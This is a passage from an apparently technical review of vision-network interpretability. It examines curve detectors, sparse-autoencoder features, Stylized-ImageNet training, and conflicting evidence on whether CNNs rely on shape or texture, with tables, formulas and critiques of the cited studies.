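Cammarata and colleagues tested the curve detectors on synthetic curves with known orientations and radii. They expressed each response in standard deviations to show how unusual it was for that channel. A drawn curve has no fur, metal or scenery, so a strong response at one orientation and a weak one at others is good evidence that the channel detects a contour, and few object-labelled channels have had a test that excludes other cues this well.

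That evidence doesn't carry over easily to a "dog" channel, because researchers can draw curves at every orientation and radius but can't draw every possible dog. A curve is also a local shape, and the curve detectors' receptive fields are at most 91 pixels wide, as calculated with the receptive-field formula for the widest branches. Researchers studied these channels closely because they were unusually easy to interpret, so they are a poor sample of the network. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) concludes that understanding the network on a larger scale needs more work, and suggests automating that work. Another reason for caution is that Cadena and colleagues found quite different early units in VGG-19 and ResNet-50, which were trained on the same photographs.

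### Sparse-autoencoder features

Some of the difficulty may come from studying channels at all. A pattern can correspond to a combination of channels, and a sparse autoencoder is a common tool for finding such combinations. It is a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations $x$ from a large set of directions $d_i$:

$$x \approx \sum_i z_i d_i$$

Training keeps most of the $z_i$ at zero for any one input. Researchers call each direction, together with its value $z_i$, a feature, and they label features much as they label channels.

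*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* applied sparse autoencoders to GoogLeNet. Some of the resulting features closely matched the known curve detectors, and others responded to orientations that had no channel. The synthetic curves worked as well for features as for channels, so the test doesn't depend on the network having a separate channel for each pattern.

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, argue that single directions are still too narrow, so they group directions into blocks that can each represent a continuously varying pattern. They found that GoogLeNet's curve detectors all read from one continuous set of curves, which suggests each detector covers only a section of it. In artificial data made from known continuous structures, a block recovered 93–97% of a structure's variance, compared with about 53% for an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

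Fel and colleagues also show two ordinary features that respond to a rabbit, one at the ears and one at the face. With blocks, the face separates further into areas for the nose and eyes. These part names come from where the features activate. As with Network Dissection, location alone can't show whether a feature responds to the outline of an ear or to its fur.

Many feature labels, like channel labels, come from looking at the images that activate the feature most. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) interprets features this way and finds one that fires on dental imagery. This method needs no list of concepts prepared in advance, but it does not show whether the feature depends on teeth or on something that accompanies them. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) tests whether features remain useful on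 unfamiliar kinds of images. A feature could pass such a test by detecting fur if the new images also contain fur.

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses ablation. The researchers ranked features by their average activation on the 50 image patches that activated each one most, and inspected the top 100 features. They chose eight that were easy to interpret and covered a variety of aircraft cues, then ran the ablations on each feature's top 50 patches. This design can show whether the network uses those eight features where they are most active. Because the researchers selected for interpretability, it isn't suited to estimating how many features have accurate labels. It also isn't suited to showing what the features do when they are less active.

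### Separating shape from texture across a whole layer

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, asked whether a layer can be divided into one part for content and another for style. Content includes an object's identity, shape and layout, while style includes texture and colours. They trained the division on pairs of images, some showing the same scene in two styles and others showing two scenes in the same style. For testing, each image had 99 others with the same content and 99 with the same style.

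Saha and colleagues divided a layer into a style part and a content part in three ways. The strictest only sorts the existing units into groups. The second rotates the layer's representation before sorting, and the loosest allows any reversible linear mixing within a set limit. To score a division, they found each image's 99 nearest neighbours in each part. The style ratio compares how often the neighbours share the image's style in the style part with how often they do in the content part. The content ratio compares how often they share its content in the content part with how often they do in the style part. A ratio of 1 means no separation. The table gives the results for Swin-Base, a vision transformer.

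| Division | Style ratio | Content ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting the units | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Rotation | 7.2 | 2.6 |
| General linear mixing | 16.1 | 5.3 |

Sorting the units barely separated content from style, so the network has no separate populations of shape units and texture units. Mixing the units linearly separated the two well. On Geirhos and colleagues' cue-conflict images, silhouettes and edge drawings, the content part responded more to shape and the style part more to texture. Linear mixing also worked best for VGG and ConvNeXt networks. The main exception was ResNets, where neither part was good at finding images with the same style.

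So there may often be no clear answer to whether a single channel detects shape or texture. The "spiralled" channel in AlexNet, which supports both answers, is consistent with this. However, Saha and colleagues trained their linear maps to find the separation, much as Hermann and colleagues trained classifiers to find shape, and the network's later layers may not use that separation. Saha and colleagues ran controls to check that the maps reveal existing structure rather than create it, but they tested the vision models by comparing neighbours, not by ablation. They suggest deleting the content part next, to see whether the network can no longer recognise objects but still judges textures correctly.

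## Training on stylized images and the change in classification

Ablation and linear mixing are applied to networks that are already trained, but Geirhos and colleagues also changed the training images. They built Stylized-ImageNet (SIN), a copy of ImageNet in which each photograph has the style of a randomly chosen painting, and trained a ResNet-50 on it. Its shape bias on the cue-conflict images was 81%, compared with 22% for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They also reported that stylized training made networks more accurate and more robust, and attributed both gains to shape bias, though later experiments give good reason to doubt that explanation.

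### Building Stylized-ImageNet

The iterative style transfer used to make the cue-conflict images takes about 14 seconds for a small picture, so re-rendering all of ImageNet would take one graphics processor about 200 days. Geirhos and colleagues instead used adaptive instance normalization (AdaIN), which Huang and Belongie (2017) introduced in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization*. At its published speed, the same job would take about nine hours.

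AdaIN passes the photograph and the painting through the first layers of VGG-19. It then adjusts each channel's activation map for the photograph:

$$\text{AdaIN}(x, y) = \sigma(y)\left(\frac{x - \mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}\right) + \mu(y)$$

Here $x$ is the channel's map for the photograph, $y$ is its map for the painting, $\mu$ is the average over all positions, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Suppose a channel has the values (1, 3, 1, 3) for the photograph, with an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. If the same channel has an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 for the painting, the new values are (6, 14, 6, 14). The channel still peaks in the same places, which preserves the layout, but its average and standard deviation now match the painting's. A second network, the decoder, turns the adjusted maps into a picture.

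A coefficient $\alpha$ sets the strength of the effect by mixing the two versions of the maps as $(1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\,\text{AdaIN}(x, y)$. Geirhos and colleagues used $\alpha = 1$, the full effect. They stylized each photograph once, using a painting drawn at random from a collection of 79,434.

Each painting is chosen without regard to the image's class, so one dog might get the brushwork of a seascape and another the flat colours of a poster. Across the training set, the main contours still help predict the label, but the surface texture is almost no help.

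Using a different transfer method for the test images had an advantage besides speed. If AdaIN had produced both sets, the network might have scored well just by adapting to AdaIN's side effects.

### Accuracy with and without useful textures

The table gives top-5 accuracy for each combination of training and test pictures.

| Network | ImageNet → ImageNet | ImageNet → SIN | SIN → SIN | SIN → ImageNet |
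|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 16.4% | 79.0% | 82.6% |
| BagNet-33 | 86.4% | 4.2% | 48.9% | 53.0% |
| BagNet-17 | 80.3% | 2.5% | 29.3% | 32.6% |
| BagNet-9 | 70.0% | 1.4% | 10.0% | 10.9% |

A ResNet-50 trained on photographs mostly fails on stylized pictures, but one trained on stylized pictures classifies photographs well, with 82.6% accuracy. That figure probably overstates how much the network learned from the stylized pictures. Geirhos and colleagues started this training from networks already trained on ImageNet because it gave better results, so some of the accuracy may come from the earlier training on photographs.

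The BagNet results show that small patches are no longer enough, even after training on SIN. The gap between BagNet-33 and ResNet-50 grows from 6.5 percentage points to 30.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that SIN forces a network to combine information over long distances. That is a little too strong, since BagNet-33 still has the right class in its top five for 49% of the stylized pictures, compared with 0.5% for guessing. With the textures randomized, much of this accuracy presumably comes from local shape, such as eyes and wheel rims. A ResNet-50 could do better than BagNet-33 by using somewhat larger pieces of the image, without using the shape of the whole object.

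### Costs and gains

Geirhos and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on both datasets together, then fine-tuned it on ImageNet alone. The table compares the versions. Object detection is the score on Pascal VOC 2007, a test of drawing boxes around objects. Corruption error comes from ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with 15 kinds of damage such as noise, blur, snow and heavy compression. It is relative to AlexNet's error, which counts as 100, so lower is better. The shape-bias figures are later measurements by Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*

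| Training | Shape bias | Top-1 on ImageNet | Object detection | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 21% | 76.1% | 70.7 | 76.7 |
| SIN | 81% | 60.2% | 70.6 | 77.3 |
| Both | 33% | 74.6% | 74.0 | 69.3 |
| Both, then fine-tuning on ImageNet | 20% | 76.7% | 75.1 | 73.8 |

Training on SIN alone lowers top-1 accuracy on photographs by 16 points. Training jointly on SIN and ImageNet and then fine-tuning raises that accuracy 0.6 points above the standard network's and improves object detection by more than four points. Geirhos and colleagues named this version Shape-ResNet and found the detection result intuitive, because the correct boxes follow the outlines of objects.

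The shape-bias column contradicts this explanation. Shape-ResNet classifies by shape no more often than the standard network, and the network with a shape bias of 81% detects objects no better than the standard one. Shape-ResNet also had much more training than the standard network, which may explain part of its gain.

The robustness results are mixed. In Geirhos and colleagues' tests, the SIN-trained network handled almost every distortion except blur better than the standard network. They argue that noise, rain and snow easily disturb a texture but leave an object's shape fairly stable. But on ImageNet-C, the SIN-trained network's average error was slightly higher than the standard network's. Its error was lower for Gaussian noise (71.2 versus 79.8) but higher for zoom blur (90.9 versus 79.9) and JPEG compression (89.3 versus 76.8). Its lower accuracy on undamaged photographs probably accounts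 for some of the higher error. Joint training reduced the error for 13 of the 15 kinds of damage.

### Whether shape bias causes the robustness

Stylizing the training pictures makes texture useless for classification, but it also makes the pictures far more varied. Either change could make the network more robust. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) separated the two in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* They used edge maps, black-and-white drawings of a photograph's contours, which remove texture without adding variety of style.

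The networks were ResNet-18s trained on 20 ImageNet classes, using different combinations of edges and styles. Every network trained on altered images had a second stage of training that included ordinary photographs. All the networks classified about 87% of undamaged photographs correctly, so differences in accuracy on damaged ones don't simply reflect general ability. The shape and texture columns show how many of 100 cue-conflict images each network classified by shape or by texture.

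| Training pictures | Shape answers | Texture answers | Accuracy on damaged photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Stylized photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Stylized edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylized photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6% |
| Stylized edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

Training on edge maps quadrupled the number of shape answers, but accuracy on damaged photographs fell slightly. The most robust network gave only 22 shape answers. ResNet-50 showed a similar pattern. The network trained on edge maps gave 164 shape answers out of 400 and scored 52.2% on damaged photographs, while the one trained on stylized images gave 141 and scored 78.2%. Stylizing the training images with other photographs instead of paintings worked almost as well.

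Mummadi and colleagues conclude that stylization helps because it varies the training pictures while keeping them close to photographs, and that the higher shape bias is a by-product. Their results show that a stronger preference for shape is not enough for robustness. They are weaker evidence that using shape doesn't help at all, because edge maps look so unlike photographs. In the second stage, the researchers had to give the edge maps a hundredth of the photographs' weight to protect ordinary accuracy.

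In another experiment, they froze the filters of a network trained on photographs and used stylized pictures to adjust only the scale and offset of its normalized channels. Shape answers rose from 63 to 130 out of 400, so a large change in shape bias doesn't require new filters. The network must already have had useful shape information but given it little weight, as Hermann and colleagues' linear classifiers also suggested.

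Gavrikov and Keuper tested the link more broadly, on 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in their training. Five of these models illustrate how weak the link is. Adversarial training uses images with small changes designed to cause errors.

| Training | Shape bias | Top-1 on ImageNet | Accuracy on damaged photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern PyTorch recipe | 17% | 80.3% | 50.0% |
| Standard | 21% | 76.2% | 41.1% |
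| Heavy, varied distortions (DeepAugment and AugMix) | 52% | 75.8% | 59.5% |
| Adversarial, strongest setting | 72% | 54.5% | 28.8% |
| SIN | 81% | 60.2% | 39.8% |

Across the 48 networks, ordinary ImageNet accuracy fell as shape bias rose. Among the networks that weren't adversarially trained, shape bias correlated moderately with better results, but only on sketches, cartoons and stylized pictures. This makes sense, because such pictures lack the textures of ImageNet photographs. These correlations don't rule out a causal effect in particular cases.

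Researchers still pursue shape bias for its supposed benefits. *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025), for example, aims to make networks robust in this way. In segmentation, where a network labels every pixel, *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness in Semantic Segmentation* (2025) reports that the proportion of stylized regions in the training images controls a trade-off between shape bias and accuracy on the original images.

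### Resisting texture without using the whole shape

A network could ignore texture by relying on small contours that look much the same in any style. Wen, Li and colleagues (2023) tested for this in *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?* Each trial had three pictures: a photograph and two copies made by texture synthesis, which keeps local patterns but scrambles the layout. The picture whose last-layer activations differed most from those of the other two counted as the network's choice. People, who saw the pictures for 0.8 seconds, picked the photograph 85.5% of the time. The standard ResNet-50 picked it 69.4% of the time and the SIN-trained one 52.6%. Guessing would give 33%.

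Wen and colleagues also mapped which pixels most affected a network trained with stylized images. For an owl, the map concentrated on an eye. An eye is a local shape, and it is a reliable cue on SIN because its outline stays round under most painting styles. The network's 81% on cue-conflict images is therefore good evidence that it resists changes of texture, but not that it uses global shape.

The drop to 52.6% may not be typical of stylized training. When Wen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on photographs plus 100 stylized pictures per class, it scored 73.3%, a little above the standard network. They trained another network to treat scrambled pictures as separate classes, and it scored 98.6%, which is unsurprising because its training included such pictures. But its accuracy on stylized pictures was 24.9%, no better than the standard network's 26.1%. Detecting a scrambled layout and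 classifying pictures with unfamiliar textures seem to be largely separate abilities.

### Training on both cues

Li, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training*, argue that a good classifier needs both shape and texture. In their experiments, a network trained to use shape did well on obelisks and badly on fur coats. One trained to use texture did well on brain coral and badly on trolleybuses, whose sides carry varied advertisements.

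Their method takes the style from another ImageNet photograph instead of a painting, and gives the result a mixed label:

$$\tilde{y} = \gamma\, y_s + (1-\gamma)\, y_t$$

Here $y_s$ is the label of the picture that supplies the shape, and $y_t$ is the label of the picture that supplies the texture. With their setting of $\gamma = 0.8$, a chimpanzee with the texture of a lemon is labelled 80% chimpanzee and 20% lemon. The network trains on these pictures alongside ordinary photographs.

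ResNet-50's top-1 accuracy rose from 76.4% to 76.9%, and the deeper ResNet-152's from 78.6% to 79.8%. ResNet-50's corruption error fell from 75.0 to 67.5, and its accuracy on sketches rose from 23.8% to 28.4%. It also became slightly better at recognising materials, so it did not lose texture recognition as it learned to use shape. Yet Gavrikov and Keuper measured its shape bias at only 26%, compared with 21% for the standard network.

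Li and colleagues also trained networks on pictures made the same way but labelled by shape alone or texture alone. In Gavrikov and Keuper's tests, the shape-labelled network classified 47.6% of damaged photographs correctly, close to the mixed-label network's 48.3%. The texture-labelled network classified 41.8% correctly, about the same as the standard network. Varied pictures alone therefore don't produce the robustness. The network seems to need training to give the same answer when the style changes. This fits Mummadi and colleagues' account if "augmentation" means varying a picture without changing its label.

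### Changing the pooling instead of the pictures

In *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026) tried to shift the bias without retraining the filters. Dilation spreads out the values that a max-pooling step compares, so a 3-by-3 window with a dilation of 2 skips every other value and covers a 5-by-5 area. Sawada and colleagues applied dilation to a ResNeXt-50, a relative of ResNet-50, and trained only its final classification layer on six small datasets.

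| Dataset | Standard pooling | Dilated pooling | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 84.7% | 86.4% | +1.7 |
| Silhouettes | 92.9% | 93.4% | +0.5 |
| Sketches | 54.5% | 53.6% | −0.9 |
| Anime faces | 70.8% | 69.2% | −1.6 |
| Textures | 46.6% | 42.9% | −3.7 |
| Dog breeds | 71.5% | 58.7% | −12.8 |

Sawada and colleagues interpret this pattern as a shift towards shape, but they did not test the network on cue-conflict images. The losses on textures and dogs are much larger than the gains on signs and silhouettes, and performance also fell on sketches, which contain little besides shape. ResNeXt-50 has a single max-pooling layer, near its input, so by the receptive-field formula the dilation widens later receptive fields by only 4 pixels. A simpler explanation is that the dilation disrupts the fine detail on which the frozen filters depend. The dog pictures come from ImageNet,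 so the original network had already trained on those breeds, which left more room for performance to fall.

Sawada and colleagues also tested a network from an earlier study by Iwata and Okuda, who had trained it on ImageNet with dilated convolutions already in place. Its accuracy rose by 3.1 points on sketches and 2.1 on silhouettes, which is better evidence of improved shape recognition, but fell to 45.0% on dog breeds.

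## What stylized training changes inside the network

A ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet (SIN) classifies cue-conflict images mostly by shape. Its channels may respond to different patterns than those of an ImageNet-trained network, or its last layer may give more weight to shape information that ImageNet-trained channels already carry. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports an experiment that kept the channels of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 fixed and trained only a new classification layer on SIN. Shape bias rose from 21.4% to 34.0%, compared with 81.4% when Geirhos and colleagues trained the whole network on SIN. A new last layer can therefore produce about a fifth of the increase, and the rest seems to need changes in earlier layers.

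Two studies of these changes seem to contradict each other. In *Shape or Texture*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) estimated that stylized training increases the share of the last layers devoted to shape and reduces the share devoted to texture. Chen and colleagues used Network Dissection and found that the SIN-trained network has more channels labelled as textures and colours, and fewer labelled as objects, than the standard network.

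### Pairs of pictures that share one property

Islam and colleagues took the photographs containing a single object from PASCAL VOC 2012, a collection in which the pixels of each object are marked. They used AdaIN, the method behind SIN, to re-render each photograph in five different textures. They could then form shape pairs, which show the same photograph in two textures, and texture pairs, which show two photographs of different classes in the same texture.

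A channel that responds to a dog's outline should have similar values for the two pictures of a shape pair. One that responds to a chequered surface should have similar values for the two pictures of a texture pair. For each channel $i$, the correlation across many pairs measures this similarity:

$$\rho_i = \frac{\text{average of } (a_i - \bar{a}_i)(b_i - \bar{b}_i)}{\sigma(a_i)\,\sigma(b_i)}$$

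Here $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the channel's values for the first and second picture of a pair, a bar marks the average over all pairs, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Suppose a channel has values 1, 3, 5 and 7 for the first pictures of four shape pairs, and 2, 2, 6 and 6 for the second. Then $\rho^2$ is 0.8 and $\rho$ is about 0.89.

The correlation gives a lower bound on the mutual information, which is how much you learn about one value from knowing the other:

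$$\text{MI}(z_i^a, z_i^b) \geq -\tfrac{1}{2}\log(1 - \rho_i^2)$$

The channel in the example has at least −½ ln(0.2) = 0.80 nats of mutual information, or about 1.16 bits. A correlation of 0.5 would guarantee only 0.14 nats. The bound assumes that the channel's values follow a bell curve, which is only roughly true in a network that sets negative values to zero.

Islam and colleagues define shape as an object's silhouette, but the two pictures in a shape pair also share their background layout and small contours, such as those of the eyes. A channel that responds to eyes in any style would count towards shape as much as one that responds to the outline of the whole animal.

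### From correlations to "numbers of neurons"

To turn the correlations into a number of neurons, Islam and colleagues used a method from Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020), in *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations*. They added up the correlations of all $N$ channels over shape pairs to get a shape score, and did the same over texture pairs. A softmax then divides the $N$ dimensions between shape, texture and a "residual" for everything else:

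$$N_k = \left\lfloor \frac{e^{s_k}}{e^{s_{shape}} + e^{s_{texture}} + e^{s_{residual}}}\,N \right\rfloor$$

The residual score is fixed at $N$, the highest sum the correlations could reach.

Applying this formula to the raw sums can't produce the published figures. For the standard ResNet-50, that would require an average correlation above 0.999 for both shape pairs and texture pairs. The scores must have been scaled down first, and the result depends on how. If the scaling sets the residual score to 1, and the texture and shape scores are then 0.6 and 0, the exponentials are 2.72, 1.82 and 1. Texture then gets 673 of 2,048 dimensions and shape gets 369, even though the shape correlations add up to zero.

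The method therefore divides up a fixed total, and the 369 channels can't be individually identified. One channel can also add to both scores if its values are similar across both kinds of pair. The allocation can be generous. When Esser and colleagues applied the method to a network that classifies coloured handwritten digits and is supposed to ignore the colour, colour still received 11 of the 64 dimensions, compared with 19 in a network trained to reproduce the whole picture.

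Islam and colleagues acknowledge that the absolute numbers depend on such choices and consider comparisons between networks more reliable. Tripathi (2023), in *Edges to Shapes to Concepts*, uses the measure this way, comparing models by their "shape factor", the fraction of dimensions that encode shape.

### More shape in the last two stages

The table shows the allocation of the 2,048 dimensions in each network's last stage. Shape-ResNet is the version trained jointly and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. The residual is what remains after subtracting the other two.

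| Network | Shape | Texture | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 349 | 692 | 1,007 |
| ResNet-50, SIN | 536 | 477 | 1,035 |
| Shape-ResNet | 376 | 640 | 1,032 |
| BagNet-33, ImageNet | 284 | 825 | 939 |
| BagNet-9, ImageNet | 276 | 841 | 931 |

Stylized training raises the shape allocation by about half and makes it larger than the texture allocation. AlexNet and VGG-16 changed in the same way. In AlexNet's last hidden layer, for example, the shape allocation rose from 729 to 1,119, and the texture allocation fell from 1,299 to 870.

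BagNet-9 shows why the phrase "276 shape neurons" is misleading. Its patches are 9 pixels wide, so none of its channels can respond to the silhouette of an ordinary-sized object. The 276 dimensions must come from tiny contours that survive restyling, from how the softmax divides the total, or both.

Islam and colleagues also report that shape allocation correlates with shape bias. That holds for the SIN network, but not for Shape-ResNet. Shape-ResNet has a slightly larger shape allocation than the standard network, but its shape bias is slightly lower, at 20.5% compared with 21.4%. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* suggests that Shape-ResNet learned better shape features but that its last layer gives more weight to texture.

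The allocation for each of ResNet-50's five stages, as a percentage of that stage's dimensions, shows where the networks begin to differ.

| Stage | Shape, ImageNet | Shape, SIN | Shape, Shape-ResNet | Texture, ImageNet | Texture, SIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 42.2 | 42.2 |
| 2 | 14.1 | 14.1 | 14.1 | 40.2 | 40.6 |
| 3 | 14.6 | 14.8 | 14.8 | 39.5 | 39.5 |
| 4 | 15.3 | 17.7 | 17.7 | 37.9 | 34.7 |
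| 5 | 17.0 | 26.2 | 18.4 | 33.8 | 23.3 |

The first three stages hardly differ across the networks. One reason may be that the stylized training started from ImageNet-trained weights, whose early filters may not have needed to change. Shape-ResNet matches the SIN network in stage 4 but is much closer to the standard network in stage 5.

In AlexNet, the difference begins in the third of five convolutional layers. Shape allocation in the standard AlexNet falls from 21.7% after the last convolution and pooling step to 18.0% in the last hidden layer, while in the SIN version it stays at about 26%. This agrees with Hermann and colleagues' finding that shape becomes harder to read out in AlexNet's final layers.

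### Outlining an object and naming its pixels

Islam and colleagues then tested how much of an object's outline they could recover from a network. They froze the network and trained small read-outs, usually three convolutional layers each, on its last activation maps for ordinary photographs. One read-out was trained to mark which pixels belong to any object, and another to name the class at every pixel. The scores are IoU percentages, averaged over the classes, and the last two columns give the scores on restyled photographs.

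| Network | Outlines, photographs | Class labels, photographs | Outlines, restyled | Class labels, restyled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 79.8 | 61.6 | 45.7 | 8.5 |
| SIN | 76.4 | 53.7 | 60.3 | 26.4 |
| Shape-ResNet | 77.8 | 58.0 | 44.5 | 9.0 |

The texture-biased ImageNet network gives the best outlines on photographs, scoring close to the 82.2 of a ResNet-50 with every layer trained for the task. This agrees with Hermann and colleagues' evidence that texture-biased networks still carry shape information.

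On restyled pictures, the SIN network does best on both tasks, but it outlines objects much better than it classifies their pixels. Islam and colleagues show a restyled bird image that the SIN network classifies correctly, although the read-outs recover only part of the bird's outline and assign many of its pixels to other classes.

The difference between 60.3 and 26.4 is partly due to scoring, because marking any object involves two classes and naming objects involves 21. Outlines are also easier in general. Even a ResNet-50 with random weights scores 58.0 for outlines on ordinary photographs, but only 6.0 for class labels. Still, if the network recognised the bird by its complete shape, a read-out should be able to label more of the bird. The result fits better with a network that recognises a few distinctive parts, like the owl's eye in Wen and colleagues' study. In a follow-up, Islam,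 Kowal and colleagues (2022) cite evidence that SIN-trained networks rely on local shape, and they propose a different training objective to encourage networks to use global shape.

Read-outs from earlier stages of the ImageNet network show that outlines become available before classes. In stages 3, 4 and 5, a single-layer read-out scores 59.6, 70.8 and 70.6 for outlines, and 10.9, 33.9 and 50.9 for class labels. The last stage apparently mostly connects regions of the picture with classes, and stylized training also has its largest effect there.

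### Keeping or removing the shape units

If the allocation is meaningful, the channels with the highest shape correlations should matter more to the SIN network than to the ImageNet one. Islam and colleagues ranked the last stage's channels by mutual information over shape pairs and, separately, over texture pairs. They then trained new read-outs using only a top percentage of the channels from one ranking. The top texture channels gave better segmentation than the top shape channels in the ImageNet network, but worse segmentation in the SIN network.

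They also tried the reverse, setting the top channels to zero without retraining the read-outs.

| Channels removed | ImageNet, outlines | ImageNet, class labels | SIN, outlines | SIN, class labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.6 | 50.9 | 76.4 | 53.7 |
| 300 shape | 61.6 | 38.0 | 58.6 | 25.8 |
| 300 texture | 66.3 | 37.6 | 55.0 | 27.9 |
| 300 residual | 62.9 | 40.0 | 62.3 | 30.1 |

Islam and colleagues point out that removing shape channels hurts the SIN network more than the ImageNet network, but the same is true of removing any kind of channel. The comparison between the two networks also isn't fair, because the starting scores match a one-layer read-out for the ImageNet network and a three-layer read-out for the SIN network.

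Within the SIN network, removing shape channels hurts the prediction of class labels slightly more than removing texture channels does, but it hurts the prediction of outlines less, which is odd if shape channels encode silhouettes. The experiment that kept the top channels is better evidence for how channels are allocated between shape and texture, because its read-outs could adapt to the channels that were kept. Neither experiment shows what any single channel detects.

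### Network Dissection of the same networks

Islam and colleagues checked their texture figures against Network Dissection by counting every channel with a texture, material or colour label. The standard ResNet-50 had 499 such channels, BagNet-33 had 592 and BagNet-17 had 623. Both methods showed texture increasing as the receptive field shrinks, except that the Network Dissection count fell to 537 for BagNet-9. All the networks in this comparison were trained on ImageNet photographs, so it didn't test whether the two methods give matching results for networks trained on stylized images.

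Chen and colleagues dissected a ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet (SIN) and found more texture and colour channels, and fewer object and part channels, than in the standard network. They also dissected a fine-tuned version that had gone back to classifying 79.7% of cue-conflict images by texture. It showed the reverse pattern, with more object channels and fewer texture channels.

Chen and colleagues' fine-tuned network appears to be Shape-ResNet, which Geirhos and colleagues trained on SIN and ImageNet together for 45 epochs (passes through the training pictures) and then fine-tuned on ImageNet for 60 more. Its texture bias of 79.7% means a shape bias of 20.3%, close to Shape-ResNet's 20.5% and far from the 34.7% of the jointly trained network before fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues describe it instead as the SIN network after further training on ImageNet, which would mean that object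 channels disappeared and then returned. Geirhos and colleagues list a network trained on SIN alone for 60 epochs, but none that was then trained further on ImageNet.

The fine-tuned network was therefore very probably Shape-ResNet. If so, it was trained on ordinary photographs at every stage and may never have lost its object channels. The comparison shows that two differently trained networks differ in both labels and shape bias, but not that fine-tuning on photographs turns texture channels back into object channels.

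### The same pattern after adversarial training

Adversarial training also makes networks prefer shape, without any restyled pictures. At each step, the computer looks for the small change $\Delta$ to a training picture $x$ that most increases the network's error $L$, then adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to classify the changed picture correctly:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\Delta} L(\theta, x + \Delta, y)\right]$$

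Chen and colleagues limited the overall size of the change to each picture, so the pictures still look like ordinary photographs. Shape bias rose to 65.3% for AlexNet, 65.6% for GoogLeNet and 70.4% for ResNet-50, an average of about 67%, compared with about 25% for the standard versions. The first version of the study, *Intriguing generalization and simplicity of adversarially trained neural networks* (Agarwal, Chen and Nguyen, 2020), gave higher figures of between 75% and 85% for the adversarially trained networks, but it also showed an increase over the standard ones.

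After stylized training, the labels of between 10% and 15% of the channels examined in the three networks shifted from objects and other high-level concepts to textures and colours. In GoogLeNet, the number of colour channels rose by 102% and texture channels by 34%, while object channels fell by 20% and part channels by 26%. The shift was often larger in later layers. For example, the number of texture channels in AlexNet's fifth layer rose from 73 to 133.

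The adversarially trained AlexNet had 30 fewer "dog" channels across its convolutional layers than the standard one, 13 fewer "cat" channels and 11 fewer "person" channels. It had 40 more "sky" channels and 12 more "ceiling" channels. Network Dissection counts sky and ceilings as objects, but a channel could match either label by responding to a large, smooth, pale area.

### Why the two methods disagree about texture

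The main reason is that the methods define a texture channel differently. In Islam and colleagues' method, a channel counts towards texture if its response tracks the surface when the picture underneath changes. Network Dissection labels a channel as texture if the places where it fires most strongly overlap best with pictures of surfaces such as banded or chequered ones.

A channel that responds to long straight edges would count as a shape channel under one definition and could count as a texture channel under the other. The sides of a bottle remain long and straight in most painting styles, so the channel would have similar values across shape pairs and add to the shape score. But Broden has no label for a straight edge or an outline, and its pictures of banded surfaces contain more long straight edges than almost anything else in the dataset, so Network Dissection could easily label the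 same channel "banded".

The adversarially trained AlexNet has a similar channel, channel 110 of the fifth layer, which Network Dissection labels "banded" with an IoU of 0.041, just above the cut-off. When Chen and colleagues deleted it, 17 shape answers and 19 texture answers changed, and they found that it helps the network recognise knives and bottles by both shape and texture. On average, the texture-labelled channels in this network mattered about equally for shape and texture answers. Such a network can gain texture-labelled channels and still classify mostly by shape, because its later layers can combine simple contours into the shape of an object or one of its parts.

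The choice of test pictures may also affect the results. Broden consists of ordinary pictures, while the SIN network's last 60 epochs of training used only restyled ones. A channel that reliably fires on dogs in restyled pictures might fire less selectively in ordinary ones and lose its "dog" label. Islam and colleagues' pairs have the opposite problem, because the SIN network was trained on restyled pictures and the ImageNet network was not. The ImageNet network's low shape score could partly reflect erratic responses to pictures unlike those it was trained on.

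Unfamiliar photographs can't be the whole explanation, because adversarially trained networks also gain texture labels and lose object labels, even though they learn from only slightly altered photographs. Differences in definition and the missing shape labels explain both cases. Running Network Dissection on restyled photographs would help measure how much familiarity contributes. Islam and colleagues' restyled PASCAL pictures would be suitable because restyling keeps the layout, so the original annotations still show where each object is.

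### More object labels with less reliance on shape

In these studies, the networks with more object-labelled channels preferred texture. A network's channel labels are therefore not a reliable guide to whether it recognises whole objects or relies on texture.

| ResNet-50 version | Shape bias | Shape allocation | Object-labelled channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 21.4% | 349 | more than SIN |
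| Shape-ResNet | 20.5% | 376 | more than SIN |
| Adversarially trained | 70.4% | not measured | fewer than standard |
| SIN | 81.4% | 536 | fewer than standard |

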